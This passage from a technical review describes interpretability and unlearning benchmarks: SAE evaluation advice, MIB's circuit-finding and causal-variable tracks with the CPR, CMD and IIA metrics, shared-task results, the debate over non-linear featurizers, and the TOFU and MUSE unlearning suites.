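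Anyone proposing a new SAE design should train it and its closest rival at several sparsity levels, with at least three seeds each, and report the spread. The safest metrics are sae-probes, reported alongside a whole-activation probe, and RAVEL, reported alongside a "no edit" row. A frozen decoder SAE should be scored on every metric, because it has the fewest learned parts that could explain a high score.

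Training takes most of the time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours per SAE on one data-centre graphics card. Comparing a new design with a rival and a frozen decoder version, using three seeds each, means training nine SAEs, which would take about 108 hours at a single sparsity level. Running the full suite on all nine adds about 17 hours on a consumer card, plus setup.

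## Testing a method that finds circuits

An SAE gives researchers a list of features but doesn't show how a model combines its parts to do a task. Circuit-finding methods are meant to show this. Mueller and colleagues built MIB because these methods were multiplying but were still hard to compare. MIB's circuit track tests them, and its other track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable.

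The circuit track treats a model as a network whose nodes are mostly attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from one node to a later node that takes its output as input. A circuit-finding method usually gives every edge or node an importance score, then keeps the most important ones.

### What the method has to explain

MIB uses a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the questions right. This leaves eleven combinations:

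| Task | Models | Training examples | Private test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Two-digit arithmetic | Llama | 34,400 additions; 17,400 subtractions | 1,000 of each |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 110 | 50 |
| Science questions, easy set | Gemma, Llama | 2,251 | 1,188 |
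| Science questions, challenge set | Llama | 1,119 | 586 |

Every example comes with a counterfactual input, a similar text that should lead the model to a different answer. Mueller and colleagues fixed these pairs in advance, so every method is tested on the same ones. Otherwise the results wouldn't be comparable, because the pair determines what the circuit has to explain. Take the question "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with brown as option D. If the counterfactual moves brown to option A, the two texts differ only in where the answer is, and the circuit will consist of components that track the answer's position. If the counterfactual changes the colour of the box instead, other components will matter.

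### How attribution methods score a connection

The basic technique is activation patching, which takes four steps for each edge from a component $u$ to a later component $v$:

1. Run the model on the original text and record $m$, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual's right answer. (A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token.)
2. Run the model on the counterfactual text and save every component's output.
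3. Run the original text again, but when $v$ reads the output of $u$, substitute the saved output.
4. Record how much $m$ changes.

That change is the edge's indirect effect. According to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), measuring it takes one run of the model per edge, and larger models have more edges and take longer to run. Even GPT-2 Small has tens of thousands of edges.

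Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{u,v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_{v_{in}} m$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original text, $z'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual, and the gradient $\nabla_{v_{in}} m$ measures the rate at which $m$ changes for a tiny change in the input of $v$. EAP needs two ordinary runs and one backward run, the computation that training uses to get gradients, but it assumes that this rate stays the same over the full change.

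EAP's estimate of an edge's effect is sometimes wrong. Suppose $m = \min(a, 1)$ for some activation $a$, which is 2 on the original text and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching would lower $m$ from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But at $a = 2$ the gradient is zero, because small changes in $a$ don't change $m$, so EAP estimates that the effect is zero and might drop a crucial edge.

EAP-IG avoids this with a technique called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the counterfactual and the original. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate becomes $-2 \times 0.4 = -0.8$, which is close to the true value. MIB includes two versions. EAP-IG-inputs blends the word embeddings of the two texts and runs the model on each blend, while EAP-IG-activations blends activations inside the model.

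*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG-inputs, found that the method works about as well as the slower activations version. The paper also tested a simpler baseline called Clean-Corrupted, which, judging by its name, uses only the two texts and no blends between them. EAP-IG beat that baseline on only one of six tasks. A suite that includes EAP-IG should ideally also include a baseline that takes so little compute and performs so similarly, but the shared-task tables that list MIB's baselines leave it out.

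MIB includes several other baselines. Some versions of EAP replace an output with its average over many texts instead of its counterfactual value. Node attribution patching scores whole components. Mask-learning methods train a switch for each edge, to turn off as many edges as possible while keeping the model's performance on the task. MIB also includes exact patching, one edge at a time.

### Turning importance scores into CPR and CMD

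To get a score on the private test set, entrants upload their files to a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and submit the link through MIB's leaderboard. The organisers then run the circuits.

In MIB, each entry has nine circuits, which contain at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the model's edges. If an entrant uploads only importance scores, the organisers keep the highest-scoring edges at each size. Uploading nine finished circuits takes more work but lets the entrant use a more sophisticated rule for selecting edges. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, so methods that select whole nodes reach these limits quickly.

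At each size, the organisers overwrite everything outside the circuit with counterfactual activations and measure $m$. Faithfulness puts the result on a common scale:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, where every edge carries counterfactual values. If $m$ is 5 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit being tested, then faithfulness is $(2+1)/(5+1) = 0.5$.

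One circuit's faithfulness shows little about a method, because any method can do well by keeping nearly the whole model. MIB therefore combines faithfulness across sizes, in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best.

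Suppose a method's circuits have faithfulness 0, 0.6, 1.2 and 1 at sizes 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends gives

$$\mathrm{CPR} = 0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1.1 = 0.94$$

The distances from 1 are 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so

$$\mathrm{CMD} = 0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.24$$

This sum doesn't account for faithfulness having to cross 1 somewhere between sizes 0.1 and 0.5. Drawing a straight line between those two points and measuring the area exactly would give a CMD of 0.19. MIB also approximates the areas with a sum over a few sizes, so anyone who reimplements the scores should copy its sum exactly.

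Because both scores give equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, they mostly reflect large circuits. In the example, everything below size 0.1 contributes 0.03 of the CPR. If one method's circuits fail at 0.5% of the edges but match the model perfectly from 1% upwards, and another's fail at 2% and match perfectly from 5%, their CMDs differ by only about 0.03, although the first method explains the behaviour with a fifth as many edges. Researchers who want circuits small enough for a person to study need the faithfulness curve as well as the scores.

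### Why CPR can exceed 1

Some components work against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Suppose six edges each add 1 to $m$, a seventh subtracts 2, and the empty circuit has $m = 0$. The full model has $m = 4$, while a circuit with only the six helpful edges has $m = 6$ and a faithfulness of 1.5. If this happens at many circuit sizes, the average faithfulness goes above 1. On the Mary-and-John sentences with Gemma, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20, so averaged over sizes, its circuits favored the right name about three times as strongly as Gemma did.

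A high CPR therefore shows that a method found the parts that help the model do the task, but not that its circuits behave like the model. In their report on the shared task, Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding circuits that make a model do a task well, and CMD for explaining the model's whole algorithm, including its mistakes. CPR also has no natural maximum, so it is hard to say how much a rise from 1.85 to 2.43 matters.

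A method should select edges differently for each of the two scores. To raise CPR, it should rank edges by signed score, so that harmful edges come last. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* ranks them by absolute value instead, because its aim is a complete explanation that includes the edges that hurt performance.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding harmful components. In the example with seven edges, the harmful edge has the largest absolute score, so it goes into the circuit first. A circuit with only that edge has a faithfulness of −0.5, which is further from 1 than the empty circuit's 0. The method's score gets worse even though it ranked the edges correctly. This is a flaw in CMD at small sizes. But ignoring harmful edges doesn't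 solve the problem if the aim is to reproduce the model, because the circuit with the six helpful edges has a faithfulness above 1. It is probably better to choose a sensible mix of helpful and harmful edges at each size, as one team did in the shared task.

### How the baselines compare

Since faithfulness can't show whether a circuit contains the right edges, Mueller and colleagues added a fifth model, from a collection called InterpBench, which they trained to contain a known circuit. They can check each method's edges against the true ones and compute an AUROC. These are scores for some of the baselines. The last five columns give CMD:

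| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Gemma | Arithmetic, Llama | Colours, Llama | Hard science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
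| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Random circuits score about 0.7 on CMD, close to total failure. A method would score $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$ if its faithfulness were 0 at all nine circuit sizes and then rose in a straight line from 0 at half the model to 1 at the whole model. Keeping a random half of a model's edges is therefore barely better than keeping none. The attribution methods easily beat this control, so they do find real information about which edges matter.

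On the name and arithmetic tasks, the better baselines usually score between 0.00 and 0.04, so a new method can hardly improve on them, and differences of 0.01 are mostly rounding. The multiple-choice and science questions leave more room for improvement.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients improve on plain attribution patching. The largest gain is on the names task with Qwen, where CMD falls from 0.15 to 0.02 or lower. But on the colour and hard science questions with Llama, plain EAP beats both EAP-IG versions, so plain EAP and EAP-IG are both worth testing on models of that size.

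Counterfactual activations also do better than averages, by 0.03 to 0.29 on the names task with GPT-2. The comparison favours them because MIB always tests circuits with counterfactual activations, so methods that also use them while searching have an advantage. The ranking is different on the artificial model with a known circuit, where EAP with average activations comes second and EAP-IG-inputs comes last among the attribution methods. But one artificial model is too little evidence to say that CMD rewards the wrong edges. Random scores got 0.44 there instead of 0.5, so the gap of 0.10 between the best and worst attribution methods may not mean much either.

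Exact patching is a disappointing reference method. On the names task with GPT-2, it reached a CPR of 2.30, higher than the 1.85 of EAP-IG-inputs. But with Qwen it scored lower than EAP-IG-inputs on both names (1.21 against 1.63) and colours (0.85 against 1.16). This is probably because exact patching measures each edge while the rest of the model is intact, whereas the faithfulness test removes most edges at once. Exact patching may therefore underrate edges that matter a lot only when their backups are removed.

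Node attribution patching did worse still. Its CPR was between 0.26 and 0.30 on seven of the eleven combinations, and a circuit that restored nothing would score 0.25. Part of the reason is probably how MIB measures circuit size, since a few nodes use up the size limit. But node circuits did very well on Llama's colour questions, where the version with integrated gradients had the highest CPR of any method, 1.87.

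### What the shared task added

The 2025 shared task on MIB was part of BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on analysing language models. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and Arad and colleagues present the best from each submission and a few variants.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods into ensembles. Their parallel ensemble averages the edge scores from EAP and the two EAP-IG versions, which worked better than taking a weighted average, the maximum or the minimum. Their sequential ensemble uses scores from EAP-IG-inputs as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower mask-learning method. The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores.

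Another team improved edge selection. An edge's score can be positive on some examples and negative on others, so they recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose sign wasn't stable. They also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for the most helpful edges and filled the rest with the edges whose scores had the largest absolute values. Finally, they replaced the usual greedy selection with integer linear programming, which searches for the best overall set of edges under a size limit.

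The third team's method, IPE, scores whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. These are the results on the three combinations that all teams entered, with CMD before the slash and CPR after it:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Colours, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| EAP-IG-activations (baseline) | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
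| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
| IPE (paths) | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | not listed / 0.45 |

The hybrid ensemble has the best CPR in all three columns, though it is tied in one. Mondorf and colleagues also claim it has the lowest CMD, but in Arad and colleagues' results this is true only for the colour questions. Its average CMD over the three columns is 0.03, the same as the EAP-IG-activations baseline. Mondorf and colleagues say they don't know whether the ensembles would work as well on other benchmarks or model architectures.

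Edge selection is harder to rank because that team entered nine of the eleven combinations. Compared with EAP-IG-inputs, its CMD was lower on three, equal on three and higher on three. It lost by a wide margin on the colour questions with Llama, where it scored 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues don't explain this. The task has only 110 training examples, so resampling them may not show reliably which edges have a stable sign. Edge selection still had a higher CPR on this task than EAP-IG-inputs, at 1.22 against 1.05. The small test set makes any single result on this task uncertain, but that alone is unlikely to explain a CMD gap of 0.31.

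Arad and colleagues write that all the submissions did about as well as the strongest baselines or better, but the 0.45 and IPE's 0.57 on names with Qwen contradict this. Their conclusion that there was no clear winner, and that the best method depends on which score a reader cares about, is sounder.

The ensembles and IPE cover only three combinations each, so most cells for the new entries are empty, and averaging across each row would compare methods on different tasks. Arad and colleagues note that teams may have left cells blank because of memory limits, slow methods or a lack of graphics cards before the deadline. They also didn't compare how much compute the methods use. The hybrid ensemble runs four methods, including one that trains a mask, while EAP-IG-inputs is a single method. A fair test would give each method the same computing time, with EAP-IG using its share for more interpolation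 steps or more examples.

Some of the published numbers also need checking. Arad and colleagues present all their scores as private-test results, but the baseline rows appear to match those Mueller and colleagues reported for the public test set. If so, the new entries were tested on names and objects that the baselines weren't, and their small gains on the names task are slightly understated. IPE's third CMD score, 0.54, is listed under arithmetic with Llama, while its third CPR score is listed under colours with Qwen, so one of them is probably in the wrong column.

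### How later papers have used the track

The leaderboard is still open, but a paper can use MIB's data and scores without relying on it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does this to test RelP, an attribution method that replaces integrated gradients with a modified way of computing gradients. The experiment is easy to follow because RelP fits into MIB's existing EAP-IG code, for both nodes and edges, and the rest of the method stays the same. The paper averages RelP's results over three random seeds but copies the other methods' scores from the original MIB paper, so those baselines are frozen. Rerunning EAP-IG with the same three seeds would have shown whether the copied scores still hold and how much they vary.

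That paper reports only CMD, on Llama 3.1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, which disagrees with how CMD treats harmful components, puts its CMD results in an appendix. Both papers disclose these choices and define the two scores. But a method can do well on one score and badly on the other, as edge selection did on Llama's colour questions, so a reviewer should ask for both scores on every combination tested and for each method's running time.

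## Testing a claim to have located a concept inside a model

A circuit shows which components matter for a task, but not what information they represent. MIB's causal variable track tests claims about that information, for example that a particular direction in a layer stores whether an addition carries a 1. If the claim is right, changing only the value along that direction should change the model's answer exactly as a different carry would.

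### Swapping the carried 1

Mueller and colleagues begin by writing a hypothesis about how a model adds two-digit numbers as a small program, called a causal model. The program sets a carry variable to 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more. It computes the last digit of the answer from the ones digits and the rest from the tens digits plus the carry. A researcher can overwrite the carry and see how the answer changes.

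An interchange intervention does the same thing to the language model. Take 17 + 25, which has a carry, and 30 + 47, which doesn't:

1. Run the model on 30 + 47 and save its activation $h'$ at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run the model on 17 + 25 up to the same place, where its activation is $h$.
3. Replace the part of $h$ that supposedly holds the carry with the same part of $h'$.
4. Let the model finish its answer.

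With the carry forced to 0, the program's answer to 17 + 25 changes from 42 to 32. If the language model also answers 32, the swap worked. An answer of 42 would mean the swap did nothing, and 77 would mean it copied over the other sum's whole answer.

The "part" that holds the carry needn't be a set of entries in $h$. A featurizer is a function $F$ that rewrites an activation as a list of features, with an inverse $F^{-1}$ that turns the features back into an activation. If $m$ is 1 for the features that supposedly hold the variable and 0 for the rest, the new activation is

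$$h^{*} = F^{-1}\big(m \odot F(h') + (1 - m) \odot F(h)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Entrants submit $F$, its inverse and the list of chosen features. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the language model's answer after the swap matches the program's:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\#\{\text{pairs where the model and the program give the same answer}\}}{\#\{\text{pairs}\}}$$

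Mueller and colleagues leave out pairs in which the model gets either original question wrong.

An IIA is hard to interpret without knowing what a featurizer that does nothing would score. For addition, half of the pairs are random, and swapping in the other input's carry changes the answer in only about half of those. In the other half of the pairs, the carry always differs. (The paper's main text describes these pairs as leaving the carry unchanged, but its example and appendix show the opposite.) A featurizer that does nothing would therefore be right on about half of the random pairs and none of the others, which is about 25% overall.

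Copying the whole answer would do better. In the paper's example of the second kind of pair, 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, removing the carry from 17 + 75 gives 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71. If the other pairs are like this, copying everything would get that half right and almost none of the random half, for a score of about 50%. MIB doesn't report either reference score for addition, though its full-vector baseline comes close to the second.

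### The baselines

MIB has five baselines, which differ in their choice of $F$ and $m$:

- The full-vector baseline swaps the entire activation.
- The neuron mask leaves the activation as it is and learns which single entries to swap. Mueller and colleagues call these entries neurons.
- The principal-component mask learns which principal components to swap.
- The SAE mask learns which features of a public SAE to swap, and adds back the part of $h$ that the SAE fails to rebuild.
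- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the features themselves. It looks for $k$ perpendicular directions such that swapping the activation's components along them produces the program's answer.

DAS and the masks all use the program's answers as training labels. DAS has more freedom, since the masks can only choose among existing features. DAS learns 16 directions for the carry and uses an eighth of the activation's dimensions for facts about cities.

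The city facts come from RAVEL, which SAEBench also uses. Half of the prompts test whether the swap changes the intended fact, and the rest test whether it leaves the other facts unchanged. Swapping everything should therefore score about 50%, just as swapping nothing does.

The track also uses the multiple-choice questions. The hypothesis there is that the model first works out the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages. The first number is the average over layers and the number in brackets is the best layer:

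| Method | Carry | Position, colours | Position, easy science | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 54 (65) | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 63 (70) |
| Neuron mask | 47 (58) | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 58 (64) |
| Principal-component mask | 37 (56) | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 62 (74) | 53 (57) |
| SAE mask | 38 (55) | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 55 (57) |
| Full vector | 35 (45) | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 47 (57) |

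DAS had a higher average than the neuron mask on 17 of 18 combinations of model and variable. The exception is the carry in Gemma, where every method scored between 29 and 33, a range Mueller and colleagues call chance. They suggest that Gemma did worse than Llama because it splits numbers into single digits. Even Llama's score of 65 is only about 15 points above what copying the answer might achieve. The models may not have a carry variable, or they may store it in a form that none of these methods can find.

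The table leaves out one variable, the letter of the right answer. Swapping the full vector at the best layer reached 99 or 100% on it in every model, because late in the model the last token's activation already contains the answer. For this variable, only the averages over layers separate the methods.

### SAE features against plain neurons

The SAE mask had a lower average score than the neuron mask in all 16 combinations where MIB tested both. The gap ranged from 1 to 14 points and averaged about 7. In the best layer, the SAE mask scored one point higher in three combinations. The neuron mask needs no SAE, so these results give no reason to train one to find a variable that a researcher can already describe.

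Mueller and colleagues also say that, except on the colour questions, SAE masks did worse than every other method but full vectors. Their results don't support this, since the SAE mask beat the principal-component mask on all six city facts and tied with it or beat it on the carry. It lost consistently only on the science questions.

The set-up may explain some of the gap. Mueller and colleagues used the same learning rate for nearly every task and didn't search the settings exhaustively, although a mask over an SAE has many more entries to learn than a mask over neurons. On the city facts, which had about 30,000 training examples, SAEs trailed by only 1 to 4 points. But on the carry in Llama, with about as many examples, they trailed by 9 points, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation.

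### A gain over the best baseline

In the 2025 shared task, one team entered two extensions of DAS. The first, the non-linear featurizer, passes the features through a small neural network during training. The second, called orthogonal, uses only a squashing function (tanh) and no extra network. These are their average scores on Llama beside those of DAS:

| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
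|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Carry | 54 | 53 | not entered |
| Position, colours | 77 | not entered | 81 |

The gains on city facts are unlikely to be due to chance, because they are large and RAVEL has 1,000 test items. The orthogonal version did not improve results on the carry, where Mueller and colleagues had hoped more complex features would help most. The team submitted no results for Gemma, the science questions or the names task.

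Arad and colleagues warn in their report on the shared task that a non-linear featurizer can potentially find any variable, including one the model doesn't have. The featurizer would then be computing the continent itself, and a high IIA would be weak evidence that Llama represents it. They call for more controls.

### Why a flexible featurizer can find anything

The warning rests on *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Sutter, Minder and colleagues. They prove that if the featurizer can be any invertible function, then any algorithm that gives the right answers can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the same task. The proof's other main assumptions are that every layer's activations still identify the input exactly, and that for every possible answer each layer has some activation that produces it.

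In rough terms, a flexible enough $F$ can compute the carry from the activation for 17 + 25, because that activation identifies the sum, and put the result in a separate feature. Swapping in a carry of 0 creates a combination, 17 + 25 without a carry, that no real sum produces. $F^{-1}$ can therefore map this combination to any activation, including one that makes the model write 32. The IIA would be perfect even if the model had never used a carry.

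The proof shows only that such a featurizer exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. In their first task, a network receives two pairs of vectors and must decide whether the pairs match, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They trained a small network to do this almost perfectly, then looked for the variables "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal". With linear featurizers, as in DAS, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear featurizers, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated a location. On a network with random weights, the most complex featurizer still scored over 80%.

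A further experiment used Mary-and-John sentences with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable was the order in which the names appear. An eight-layer non-linear featurizer reached nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the 410-million-parameter model throughout training and even before it began, although the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. Non-linear featurizers also matched the two smallest models to the algorithm, although those models never learned the task. Linear featurizers came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

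In one attempt, Sutter and colleagues failed to find a variable that copies the first vector. IIA stayed around 50% with every featurizer. They think their non-linear featurizer was too small. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that every flexible featurizer will succeed in practice.

### Replies to the argument

The simplest reply is to allow only linear featurizers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. On that evidence, the restriction does little harm. But it assumes something about how models store information, which researchers want the method to help settle.

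Linear featurizers can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues found that the IIA of their linear featurizers was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the featurizers were learning some of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the hypothesised variable. In one of its tasks, the more flexible of two linear maps could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. The paper still recommends flexible maps where simple ones fail, provided researchers check the results carefully. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related formal point that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the model represents a variable.

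A better reply is to require the featurizer to work on new examples. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the proof describes an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained on one set of names and tested on another, the non-linear featurizer's IIA was low, which is strong evidence that it had memorised names. Benchmark builders can use the same test. However, the featurizers in the main experiments did generalise to unseen sentences, so an ordinary held-out set isn't enough.

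The dispute repeats the earlier one about probes. Pimentel and colleagues' rule was to choose the most accurate probe, but applying it to featurizers would always favour the featurizer most able to invent the variable. Sutter and colleagues, who include Pimentel, offer no general rule for trading accuracy against complexity and recommend deciding case by case.

It's not clear how far the theorem applies to the shared-task entries. Arad and colleagues write that the non-linear featurizer's extra network runs only during training. If so, the organisers may have scored a plain linear map, and the gain may come from easier training. The two entries scored almost the same on city facts, although one is much more flexible. If the variables came from the featurizers rather than the model, the more flexible one would probably have gained more. Both points favour the entries, but a control is still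 needed.

### Controls the suite would need

The most important missing control is a randomly initialised Llama. A random model has no information about which continent Paris is in, so a featurizer that scored well on it would have learned the geography during its own training. If the new featurizers also beat DAS by 8 or 9 points on the random model, their gain on the trained model isn't evidence about what Llama has learned. Running this test would require changing one MIB rule, because the benchmark drops questions that the model gets wrong, and a random model would get nearly all of them wrong.

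The second is a control task like Hewitt and Liang's. The organisers could assign each city a random continent, train the featurizer so that the model answers with these continents after a swap, and report the score beside the score for the real continents. Sutter and colleagues note that CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of interpretability methods, had already applied such control tasks to interventions. A nonsensical link, such as gender controlling verb number, would serve the same purpose.

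The test should also use cities that were absent from training, just as MIB's private test for the Mary-and-John sentences uses new names. A featurizer should work on new cities only if it has found where Llama stores continents, rather than memorised a list.

The scores for DAS in the shared task are identical to those in the original MIB paper, where its settings were not thoroughly searched. A fair comparison would tune DAS as carefully as the new entries and give every method the same number of features, since swapping more features gives a method more room to change the model's answer. It would also report scores for featurizers of several sizes on both the trained and the random model, to show whether extra flexibility helps only on the trained model, which could have learned the concept.

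## Testing an unlearning method, with relearning attacks included

Researchers often want to remove knowledge from a model, such as private data that a person has asked a company to delete or information that could help someone build a weapon. Retraining the model without the unwanted data would work but usually costs too much, so machine unlearning methods edit the trained model instead. These methods are hard to test because a model that answers a question wrongly may still have the knowledge.

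TOFU, MUSE and WMDP are the most widely used unlearning suites, and OpenUnlearning puts all three in one codebase. The suites come with many baselines, but none of the three includes a relearning attack in its main scores for comparing methods.

### TOFU and its invented authors

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on made-up knowledge. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, and the team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs. An unlearning method must then remove what the model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (the forget set) and preserve what it learned about the others (the retain set). In a trial batch of 50 authors, GPT-4 had most of them born in the 1970s and often used words like "echoes" and "shadows" in their book titles. A model could have guessed some of these details without any training on the authors,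 so the team put random birthplaces, genres and parents' jobs into GPT-4's prompt.

Because the authors are fictional, no pretrained model has been trained on facts about them. Maini and colleagues could therefore produce the ideal result with little compute, by fine-tuning the same base model on the retain set but not the forget set. This retain model is the upper reference.

To compare an unlearned model with the retain model, they calculate a truth ratio for each question $q$ in the forget set:

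$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, the five $\hat a$ are wrong answers in the same format, and the exponents adjust for length. If the right answer is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", a wrong one might replace "Historical Fiction" with "Romance". The ratio is low for a model that remembers the author. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

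The forget quality of a method is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the truth ratios from the unlearned model with those from the retain model. The test finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|$$

$F_U(x)$ and $F_R(x)$ are the shares of questions on which the unlearned model and the retain model have a truth ratio of at most $x$. With $n$ questions, solving the paper's rejection rule for the significance level gives, for small p-values,

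$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

A high p-value is good here, because it means that the test couldn't tell the models apart.

This makes forget quality depend heavily on the size of the forget set. Before any unlearning, the Llama model had a p-value of about $2.4 \times 10^{-19}$ on the largest forget set (400 questions), which the formula converts to a gap of about 0.33. On the smallest set (40 questions), the same gap would give a p-value of about 0.03. To pass the usual threshold of 0.05, a method must get the gap below about 0.10 on 400 questions but only below 0.30 on 40. Forget quality is therefore not comparable between the three sets, and a pass on the smallest is weak evidence that the models are alike.

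Model utility measures what the method left intact. Like AxBench's steering score, it is a harmonic mean, here of nine scores:

$$\text{model utility} = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/s_i}$$

The nine scores come from applying three measures to three sets of questions. The measures are the probability of the right answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one (ROUGE), and $\max(0, 1 - R)$. The question sets cover the remaining fictitious authors, real authors, and facts about the world. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.1, model utility is 0.48, while the ordinary average would be 0.81.

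TOFU's four baselines are all forms of fine-tuning:

- Gradient ascent raises the training loss on the forget set, which makes the right answers less likely.
- Gradient difference does the same while lowering the loss on the retain set.
- KL minimisation also raises the loss on the forget set, but keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to what they were.
- Preference optimisation trains the model to answer questions about the forgotten authors with phrases like "I'm not sure", alongside ordinary training on the retain set.

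None of the baseline unlearning methods worked. On the smallest forget set, they all stayed below a forget quality of 0.05, and training for ten epochs instead of five didn't help. On the larger sets, some models reached a high forget quality only after they had become useless. For example, one answer about an author's next book ended in "running running running".

A model that outputs gibberish can pass the forget-quality test, as Maini and colleagues point out, because it gives right and wrong answers similar, very low probabilities. Such a model scores low on model utility, so neither score means much alone.

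Five months after TOFU appeared, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the smallest set. That set has only 40 questions, so a gap of about 0.1 is small enough to get that score, but on 400 questions the same gap would score about 0.04 and fail. The method also came closest to the retrained model's ROUGE score on the two larger sets, which is better evidence. In late 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) still called TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

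### MUSE and its six criteria

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *MUSE* from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books to make the test closer to real deletion requests. They took base models that had not trained on these texts, fine-tuned one copy on all the texts and another on only the retain set, and used the second as the retrained reference.

Three of their criteria are for the people whose data the model should forget. The model shouldn't continue a passage word for word, answer questions about its content, or reveal that the passage was in the training data. To test for this last problem, Lee and colleagues use a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's confidence whether it trained on a text. They compare its AUROC for separating forgotten texts from unseen ones with the AUROC for the retrained model:

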